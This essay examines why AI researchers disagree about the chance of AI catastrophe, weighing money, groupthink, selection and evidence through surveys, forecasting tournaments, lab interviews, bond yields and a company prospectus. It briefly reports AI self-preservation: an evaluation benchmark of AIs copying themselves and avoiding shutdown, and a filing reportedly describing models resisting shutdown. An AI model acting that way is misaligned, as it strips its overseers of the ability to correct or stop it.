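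The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions in the 2023 survey came from the perspective of people who already expect doom. Some told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers believe. But the main extinction question asks about "future AI advances" without requiring that assumption, so a respondent who thinks superhuman machines are impossible can answer zero.

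Forecasts of when AI will match people depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. Asked instead when every occupation could be fully automated, respondents gave a date 69 years later. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey. Because the two questions describe similar levels of ability, many respondents can't have been reporting a settled forecast.

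Grace answered her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She could point out that four different wordings of the question about the chance of catastrophe produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. That is much better than a difference of 69 years. The 10% median is odd, though, because that wording asked only about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, which cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind.

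Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. The extra detail may have made disaster easier to imagine, as vivid stories do in an availability cascade. If so, part of some researchers' p(doom) comes from an ordinary habit of mind unrelated to their employer or friends.

Critics also object to the survey's sponsors. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz funded much of the work on existential risk. A sponsor's interests may influence which questions a survey asks, though the sponsor can't dictate how 1,580 respondents answer them. When a separate study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio.

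These results are compatible, because a homeowner can think there is a 10% chance of an earthquake and still mention the mortgage when asked what worries her. Answers to the 2024 survey's question about the next thirty years showed a similar pattern. About 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A funder mainly worried about deepfakes could have got a very different headline from the same people.

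### Do worried researchers know more?

Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the ideas of AI safety and what they thought of the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he describes one cluster of experts who regard AI as a tool that its makers can control and another who regard it as an agent that may escape control.

Of the 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many didn't know the arguments. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

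Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better. On this reading, experts become worried because they learn something, and those who aren't worried mostly haven't heard the case for concern. AI Impacts' 2023 survey would also fit this reading, since respondents who had thought more about the question gave higher estimates.

But worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety. A researcher who already suspects that AI is dangerous is more likely to look up instrumental convergence than one who finds the subject silly. This selection effect would make familiarity correlate with worry even if reading never changed anyone's mind.

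A third explanation is that people pick up both the vocabulary of AI safety and alarm about AI from their friends. Someone who joins an AI safety reading group will learn its terms and may adopt its members' level of alarm in order to belong. A correlation between knowing the terms and being alarmed is therefore little evidence that learning them caused the alarm.

Field's questions also tested familiarity with ideas that mostly come from one side of the debate. A test on the difficulty of manufacturing viruses, or on failed predictions about AI, might have found gaps in knowledge among the most worried experts. His results still make it harder to claim that skeptical experts have generally studied the case for catastrophe and found it unconvincing, but they don't show that studying it would change those experts' minds.

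### Inside the frontier labs

Interviews can reach frontier researchers whom the big surveys miss. Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The participants came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. The interviews covered whether AI could take over the work of improving AI, and whether that could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of systems builds a better one more quickly than the last.

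Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common concerns were that it would concentrate power and that progress would speed up behind closed doors. They disagreed about when AI research would be automated and what governments should do. University researchers were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs.

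Financial incentives could explain the split, since explosive growth would make a lab's shares extremely valuable. Selection could also explain it, because someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has a good reason to join a company building it. Or the lab researchers may know more, from using unreleased models and seeing how much of their own work those models could do. The interviews do not rule out any of these explanations. They are evidence against the idea that people at the labs deny every danger that would embarrass their employers, because a warning about secret, accelerating progress is a criticism of those employers.

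The split is over growth, not p(doom). A lab researcher could expect an intelligence explosion and think it will go well, while a professor might expect slow progress and still fear a bad outcome. Twenty-five people are also too few to estimate how common either view is.

The interviews also took place before the Hugging Face attack. A year later, in October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% said it wasn't plausible at all. The poll is small, but it suggests that worry about self-improving AI is not mainly a frontier-lab opinion today.

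People interviewed on film by Palisade Research gave more personal answers. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. When the conversation turned to marketing, his colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab paid her.

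According to SMARTmania, Palisade itself warned that it found interviewees through its contacts, that most of those who agreed to talk had something they wanted to say, and that safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews are evidence that some well-placed people are seriously worried, but they can't show what a typical engineer at those companies believes.

### Are senior staff more worried?

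Samuel Marks says that Anthropic's senior employees are generally more concerned about AI risk than its junior ones. Senior people usually own more shares, so they should worry less if equity were the main influence and made people complacent. Marks sees his colleagues every day, but he was giving an impression rather than reporting the results of a poll.

Selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose a company's first 100 employees join because they fear AI, with an average p(doom) of 25%. The company then becomes famous and hires 900 more people, who average 8%. If most senior jobs go to early employees, the average p(doom) among senior staff will be about three times that of junior staff, although nobody has changed their mind. Anthropic's history makes this explanation quite likely there.

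Senior employees may also see more worrying evidence, such as test results that don't circulate widely, or may have spent longer among people who expect disaster. Equity could still have made them more complacent, say by leading them to lower their estimate of the risk from 40% to 25%. Marks's claim is a problem only for the theory that equity outweighs every other influence.

Comparing senior and junior employees who joined in the same year could help separate these explanations. If the senior employees were still more concerned, differences between the people who joined in different years would not explain the gap. It might then come from what senior employees know, though the company could also have promoted the most worried people from each year's intake.

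### Months of argument, very little movement

If people disagree because they have heard different arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various risks made forecasts, debated them in teams and could win money for arguments that persuaded others. The two groups' final median forecasts of AI risk were still far apart.

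| Event by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Press accounts sometimes mention only one of these groups. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction as near 3%, which was the specialists' figure. The superforecasters thought extinction was about one-eighth as likely.

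Social explanations have some support here, because 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. But selection explains that difference as easily as groupthink does, since the institute sought people who studied existential risk, many of whom belong to that movement. The specialists also didn't expect the end of the world. Their median of 3% was lower than the 5% that ordinary AI researchers gave in 2023, although AI Impacts asked those researchers a different question, which also counted disempowerment.

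Neither group foresaw AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance by then, and the specialists 8.6%. The specialists were closer, but the institute later found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk, so that accuracy didn't show which side to believe.

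In 2023 the institute ran a more intensive version of the exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose 22 participants for their opinions. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, while most of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, talking to experts and questioning one another.

During the study, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent evaluators concluding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only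 about one percentage point.

This result is evidence against the view that skeptics are merely ignorant. The least worried experts in Field's study knew little about AI safety, but the skeptics in the collaboration spent weeks learning about it from the people most able to explain it, and they barely changed their views. The institute had picked them for their skepticism, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. The newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk, who had chosen to come, changed their views much more in an hour.

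Simple conformity doesn't explain the result well either, because people who wanted to please those around them should have drifted towards the middle of a mixed group. But participants may have cared more about the opinions of friends and colleagues outside the study, and a superforecaster who suddenly announced a p(doom) of 20% might have had to justify it to them.

### Different starting points

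The institute concluded that much of the disagreement came from people's basic assumptions about the world. The skeptics thought the claim that eight billion people would die out within decades was extraordinary and needed extraordinary evidence. The concerned participants thought building something more intelligent than humanity was already extraordinary, so they wanted evidence that it would be safe. Neither starting point is obviously irrational.

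These assumptions act as priors, the probabilities people hold before they consider new evidence. Suppose a skeptic starts at 0.1% and a worrier at 20%, and both read a report that is three times as likely to appear if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Both should multiply their odds by three, which moves the skeptic to 0.3% and the worrier to 43%. The gap between them grows from about 20 points to about 43, even though they responded equally well to the report.

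If the skeptics' prior was reasonable, so was their stubbornness after eight weeks, though an observer could easily mistake it for polarization or motivated reasoning. To raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Few test results or resignations are nearly that strong.

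Differing priors can explain why discussion fails, but not where the priors came from. Someone may think AI catastrophe is an extraordinary idea because she has studied history carefully, or because everyone at her university laughs at it. Someone else may have formed the opposite prior through science fiction, an effective altruism meetup or long thought about evolution. Money and friends could have had all their influence on these priors before the collaboration began.

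The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave a 30% chance. So the skeptics mostly doubted that AI would ruin human life this century, but they didn't find the idea itself ridiculous. One would expect them to find it ridiculous if they dismissed it to avoid looking foolish.

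Assumptions about regulation may also explain some of the gap. A commenter on Hanania's post suggested that some optimistic forecasts already allow for governments banning or restricting the technology.

### The newest expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, so it can check their shorter-term forecasts as the dates arrive. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For instance, the experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public predicted 10%. But the median expert expected considerably less progress than the heads of the leading labs do.

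In late spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article calls the institute's polls the best attempt at an answer that its writers know of. Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill everyone was "probably not", though it considered the odds still worryingly high.

AI experts expect more from AI than the public does, and they are also more optimistic about it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. On this question, the result contradicts the common view that experts are terrified and the public is complacent. Experts' financial interests, their greater knowledge, or a tendency for optimists to enter the field could explain the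 difference.

Experts might be afraid to state an unpopular view in front of colleagues, so anonymous surveys can help show what they believe. In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. If experts expressed concern only to fit in with colleagues, they should have expressed less of it when answering anonymously.

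IDM also gives the definition of catastrophe, which was much broader than extinction. It included losses of more than $100 billion, more than a million deaths, and civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A person could expect several of these and still have a p(doom) close to zero. Anonymity also doesn't prevent sincere mistakes, and experts who read one another's reasons between rounds could still copy them.

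### Who is most certain?

The heads of AI labs expect faster progress than the median expert does, but many of their own researchers say they are unsure. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a similar pattern in his study of nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who built the guidance systems had doubts because they knew how many assumptions lay behind the claimed accuracy. Officials who relied on the missiles but hadn't built them were much more confident. People farther away had the most doubts, especially if they opposed the missiles or favored a rival weapon.

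MacKenzie called this the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest among people one step away from the technology. In AI, these people might be executives, investors, corporate customers or policy staff, who depend on what researchers tell them but don't see each failed experiment. They might also include activists who learned the argument that AI could cause extinction from researchers and repeat it with more confidence than the researchers have. Being one step away from the research could therefore make people overconfident about either safety or doom, even if they have no financial incentive or wish to fit in.

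A single probability estimate can make uncertainty look like worry. An engineer who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30% should state a p(doom) of 15.5%. She then looks frightened compared with a customer who is sure it is 1%, and complacent compared with an activist who is sure it is 90%. Marks's senior colleagues might give higher estimates than junior ones partly because they are less certain that the company's safety measures work. Researchers could check this by asking each person for a range as well as a best guess.

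Later research found that people who build a technology aren't always the ones who doubt it most. In 2005, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen reported that some climate modelers were so attached to their models that they were slow to recognize the flaws, while scientists who worked with atmospheric observations could be more critical. AI researchers may be in the same position. Someone who has trained a model for two years knows its failures better than almost anyone, but she has also committed that much of her career to it and may hold shares whose value depends on it.

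## What evidence could tell the explanations apart?

Money and groupthink both make expert warnings about AI less informative, but in different ways. Suppose a listener who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe hears a warning from the director of a charity that raises more money when people are frightened. The director would give this warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The listener should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 80/60 or about 1.33, and this raises her estimate only to 6.6%.

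An engineer whose shares would fall if people believed her warning has a reason to keep quiet. If she would warn 40% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, her warning is eight times as likely if the danger is real. It would raise a listener's estimate of the danger from about 5% to about 30%. Warnings from about seven charity directors, each with independent reasons, would have the same effect.

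If three such engineers had each studied separate evidence, their warnings would multiply the odds by 512 and bring the listener to 96%. But if two of them had only repeated what the third told them, the three warnings would count as one and she should stay at 30%, even if all three engineers were sincere and stood to lose money by speaking. Financial incentives therefore weaken each person's testimony, while groupthink reduces the number of independent testimonies. A listener who checks only for conflicts of interest won't notice that the engineers are repeating each other.

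These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ratios. To estimate them, researchers would have to find out what experts privately believe and what changes their minds.

### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

The financial crisis of 2008 led to a similar argument about insiders. The official American inquiry wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" before the crash, which suggests that Wall Street saw the danger and kept selling mortgage investments anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this idea by examining what people in the mortgage business did with their own homes. Those decisions are useful evidence of what they believed, because a banker who may have to sound optimistic about property at work still has no reason to lose his own money on it.

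They drew a sample of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgages, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of a 2006 Las Vegas conference for the securitization industry, which bundles loans into investments. They used public records to trace the homes each manager owned between 2000 and 2010, and did the same for two comparison groups. One was 400 analysts who worked for similar financial firms but studied the shares of large companies other than homebuilders. The other was 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in property, matched to the managers by age and location.

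House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. Managers who expected the fall should have sold homes in the last years of the boom, or at least avoided buying more, but on average managers did neither.

| | Mortgage managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
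| Second homes or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Return on a notional portfolio of homes and cash, 2000–2010 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 35.7% |

The managers bought more homes than the analysts in 2005, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, even after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for whether people already owned several homes. The difference between managers and lawyers could have been due to chance. After a similar adjustment for age, the managers' return over the whole period was 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts'.

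Bonuses might explain some of the buying, since the managers' average income when they bought a home was 37% higher during the boom than before it. But a manager who expected a crash would also have expected the bonuses to stop, and would have spent less on a home relative to her pay. Cheng and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Managers also sold many of their boom-time homes in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs, so they seem to have overestimated how long their high pay would last.

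Managers who sold mortgage investments should have known the most, but they lost more by buying and selling homes than managers who bought such investments. Managers at firms whose shares did worst in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, also lost more than those at firms whose shares did best.

This is good evidence against knowing deceit, because someone who secretly expects a crash doesn't buy a second house. It isn't conclusive, because Cheng and colleagues couldn't see each person's whole finances, and some managers may have bet against housing in other ways, though that was difficult at the time. The managers also weren't risky borrowers themselves, so one of them could have known that the loans she sold were terrible and still have thought that houses in her own suburb were safe.

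The study by Cheng and colleagues can't separate groupthink from motivated belief, because both produce sincere optimism. A manager would buy a second house whether he had talked himself into trusting the market because his bonus depended on it, absorbed that trust from his colleagues, or gone into mortgages because he had always believed in property. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish between reasons for being unaware of the bubble, and that even a perfectly rational person might have missed it. They mention groupthink as one possible cause and warn that changing how Wall Street pays people may not prevent the next crisis.

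In one of their comparisons, covering 19 firms that employed people from both groups, 78 mortgage managers still bought more homes than 136 analysts in some years of the boom. The culture of the whole firm therefore can't be the only cause. But the mortgage department had its own bonuses and its own friendships, so this comparison can't separate their effects. That would require comparing people in the same department with different pay, or people in different departments with the same pay.

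### What each explanation predicts

Researchers could look for similar traces among AI experts. The table below shows the pattern each explanation would produce on its own, whether the experts are warning of catastrophe or playing it down.

| | Deceit | Motivated belief | Groupthink | Selection | Real evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private and public statements** | They differ, and the public version is the one that pays | They agree | They mostly agree, but some members hide doubts | They agree | They agree |
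| **Beliefs before and after joining** | Private belief stays the same while public statements change | Belief drifts towards whatever suits the person's new interests | Belief drifts towards the team's view | The person held the view before joining | Belief changes when the person learns something specific |
| **Vesting or leaving** | The person speaks differently soon after the money is safe | Belief shifts slowly, if at all, as the stake shrinks | Belief lasts until the person's social circle changes | Nobody changes their mind, but the group's average changes as people leave | Belief stays the same unless new information arrives |
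| **Estimates before and after discussion** | Private estimates stay put | People defend the estimate that suits them | Estimates move towards the leader or the majority without new evidence | Members already agree before they talk | Estimates follow the quality of the arguments, including a minority's |
| **Response to new incidents** | Public statements follow whatever pays | People accept welcome news and explain away unwelcome news | The group settles on one interpretation, often the leader's | People respond from different starting points | People revise their estimates in the same direction, including when it is inconvenient |

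Comparing private with public statements can expose deceit, but it barely helps to distinguish the other four explanations. Asking people for their estimates before they start a job helps to separate selection from the effects of the job. Recording estimates before and after a discussion is probably the best way to tell groupthink from motivated belief, because an employee's shareholding doesn't change during the discussion.

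Vesting is of limited use for telling these explanations apart. Once her shares vest, an employee can resign without losing them, so she may feel freer to contradict her boss. But until she sells them, she still gains if the price rises.

People with different priors can reasonably change their estimates of AI risk by different amounts after the same accident, so the direction of their changes over several incidents is more informative than the size. Someone who lowers her estimate after every reassuring safety test but never raises it after an alarming one is probably making a mistake that her prior can't explain.

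In most surveys of AI researchers, each person responded only once, so the results reveal little about how anyone's beliefs change. People's behavior provides some other evidence.

### Resigning and staying

Kokotajlo and Coxon put equity at risk by leaving as they did, so they were probably not lying for money. Their departures are much weaker evidence against groupthink, because people often make sacrifices for beliefs they got from their friends, and a close group may admire a member who resigns on principle.

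Public resignations also come from a tiny share of the staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi. If one in a thousand publicly resigned in protest each year, however dangerous the technology was, the company would have about five such resignations a year. They would be evidence of growing danger only if they became more frequent, or if a safer company of the same size had fewer.

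One could also argue that the employees who stay don't really believe in the danger, because an engineer who thought her industry had a 10% chance of killing everyone would quit.

The comparison with housing shows a weakness in this argument. A mortgage manager who expected a crash could protect himself by selling his house, but an engineer who expects extinction can't protect herself by resigning. If her resignation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and she would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, then at that rate the extra safety is worth $10 to her. A selfish person could therefore sincerely believe in a 10% risk of extinction and keep a job that pays hundreds of thousands of dollars.

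For someone who cares about everybody, the same one-in-a-million reduction would save 8,000 lives on average, which is a strong reason to give up a salary. An unselfish believer who stays must therefore think that leaving would do no good or that staying does more. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who holds a version of this view, said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. He may well be right, but motivated reasoning would also lead a well-paid person to conclude that their job makes the world safer. An engineer who makes models faster should find that conclusion harder to defend than a safety researcher does. Staying may therefore point to a distorted belief about one's own usefulness, even in someone who sincerely fears AI.

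Staying at an AI lab is weak evidence that an employee doesn't believe in the danger. If 97% of employees who privately dismiss the danger stay in a given year, and 90% of those who believe in it also stay, then learning that a particular employee has stayed should lower an outsider's estimate of the probability that she believes in it from 50% to 48%.

### Saving for a future that may not come

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and some evidence suggests that they behave accordingly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish collected several examples in a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum essay. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also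 found that, during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less.

Pension contributions would be weak evidence that lab employees who talk about extinction don't believe what they say. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is only about 1% a year. An American man of about sixty has a similar chance of dying in any given year, and he can believe that and still have good reason to save.

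Expecting powerful AI can also be a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents an economic model in which households that expect such technology try to build up wealth before it arrives. Lab researchers who dread joining a "permanent underclass" reason similarly. A researcher with a large pension may expect abundance, upheaval or nothing unusual, so her savings are poor evidence that she doesn't fear AI.

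Unusual spending might be more informative. An employee who empties her pension to travel with her children has probably stopped planning for old age, but an outsider would still have to ask why. Buying rural property, which Coxon said some colleagues were considering, fits fear of social collapse better than fear of extinction, because a farm would be useless if everyone died.

### What the bond market believes

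Chow and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether financial markets expected AI to transform the world. Most bond investors don't work at AI labs or belong to the same social circle as people who do, and they lose money when they are wrong. Bond prices would be valuable independent evidence if they reflected what these investors thought.

The argument uses a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

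r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (partly because they might die), g is the growth rate, and σ is how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. People who expect to die soon or become much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest.

If people discount future wellbeing by 1% a year, and each percentage point of expected growth adds a point to the real interest rate, then a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise that rate from 3% to 31%. The real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the bonds were severely mispriced.

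Chow and colleagues' argument is much stronger against explosive growth than against a moderate risk of extinction. Even if every investor believed in a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, that would add only about one percentage point to ρ. They suggest treating prices as roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If only investors with a tenth of the wealth believed in that risk, the interest rate would rise by around a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves it.

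Investors also have little reason to estimate the odds of extinction. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the essay, pointed out that no analyst will be paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Investors couldn't spend the winnings from a correct bet on extinction. Comparing the prices of different investments doesn't reveal the odds either. Zvi remarked that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will "perform identically". The gap between their prices therefore depends only on what investors expect if people survive.

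Economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe investments falls to nearly zero. This can happen if AI enriches shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds save more because they expect to become poorer.

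The best evidence so far comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026). Andrews and Farboodi examined how yields on US government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. By the simple formula, yields should have risen if a release made explosive growth or extinction seem closer. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that coincided with a shift toward earlier predicted dates for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

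Taken literally, the standard theory implies that the average release either lowered expected growth or reduced the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. If all 30 reductions had lasted, they would have lowered that yearly probability by nearly three percentage points in total, so investors would have had to start with an estimate at least that high, which seems implausible. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

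Research on bond yields suggests that investors take transformative AI seriously. This counts a little against the claim that only a small, insular community believes in it. But bond yields can't show whether investors share that community's fear, because good and bad outcomes can affect yields in the same way.

### A warning with legal force

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, contains warnings that are riskier to invent than a remark in an interview, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. The State of AI, a news site, noted in September that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, but that its officers and directors would soon have to sign a document about it.

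Anthropic's warnings about AI remained in its S-1 after legal review. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. CBS News reports another warning, that AI systems used to build their successors might pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

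However, investors can also sue over an omission, so a company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% has nearly as much reason to warn that AI *could* pose an existential risk as one that puts it at 10%. The warning is true at either figure. If the less worried company would include it 90% of the time and the more worried one 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, lower than the charity director's.

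Statements about what has already happened are more informative, because evidence can prove them false. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* mentions reports that the filing describes some models as having shown "self-preserving" behavior to avoid shutdown. A company would take a serious legal risk by making that up. This supports the claim that models sometimes misbehave, but it is far from showing that they will kill everyone.

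The same article reports that Anthropic warned a catastrophic incident might cause damage too large to insure. Insurers have their own money at stake and no obvious reason to join in an AI company's marketing, so their prices would be useful evidence. A refusal to sell insurance is weaker evidence, since an insurer may decline to cover even an unlikely event if one claim would bankrupt it.

Researchers could also compare what an executive tells investors, the public and his staff. If Amodei's estimate of the risk changed with his audience in private as well, that would suggest deceit. The milder tone of the prospectus isn't enough to show deceit, because lawyers help write such documents. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's prospectus would handle a risk factor like "we might cause the end of civilization".

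### A study of lab employees

Researchers could learn much more by surveying lab employees repeatedly. A university team might survey staff at several frontier labs every three months for three years, including people who had accepted a job but not yet started, and keep surveying those who left. An independent organization would match the answers to each person's team, start date and approximate shareholding, and the labs would never see individual responses.

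Survey respondents would estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by a fixed date, with an uncertainty range. They would also guess their own team's median answer and give the figure they would be willing to state publicly. Wrong guesses about teammates' answers would reveal pluralistic ignorance, and a gap between the private and public figures would suggest either deceit or fear of speaking openly.

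Researchers could measure the group's influence by sending every team the same report on a new safety test and asking each person to respond alone. Half the teams, chosen at random, would then discuss the report before everyone answered again, while the rest would answer again without discussion. If the teams that discussed the report moved closer to a shared view than the others did, that would show the effect of discussion. A record of the arguments would help show whether people had learned something or just followed the majority. Researchers could also randomize whether the team leader spoke first or last. If the team's final estimate depended heavily on that order, groupthink or an information cascade would explain the estimate better than evidence would.

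Financial incentives are harder to study because researchers can't assign wealth at random, but differences in when people were hired create similar variation. Two engineers who do the same work but joined six months apart may own shares of very different value because the price rose sharply between their start dates. Companies that go public also usually forbid employees to sell shares for some months, so researchers could compare employees' beliefs before and after that period ends. If people who sold most of their shares then became more worried about their own company's models than similar colleagues who kept theirs, motivated belief would become more plausible.

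Such a study would be large but feasible. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a single survey would need about 700 people with large shareholdings and 700 with small ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between the groups. If the researchers instead followed the same people over time, and the changes in their answers had a standard deviation of eight points, about 110 people in each group would be enough.

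Several problems would remain. Comparing people who joined within a few months of each other reduces the other differences between early and late employees but doesn't remove them. Employees choose when to sell their shares, and those who already distrust the company may sell first. News of a more capable model can also raise both the share price and the danger, so an employee may become richer and more frightened on the same day without either change causing the other.

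Friendship and money would also be hard to separate completely, because teammates often see the same test results, eat lunch together and become rich at the same time. A student who has long wanted to work at a lab may have adopted its view of AI well before applying, either because of the salary or because everyone she admired held it. A survey taken just before she started would then make her belief look like selection, even though money or the people she admired had already shaped it.

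Employees who refused to take part in a survey might differ from those who agreed, and anonymity would be hard to guarantee on a team of six where only one person owns $20 million in shares. The companies might also refuse. If a survey found, for example, that a listed AI company's median engineer puts the chance of human extinction at 15%, shareholders could use that finding in a lawsuit against the company.
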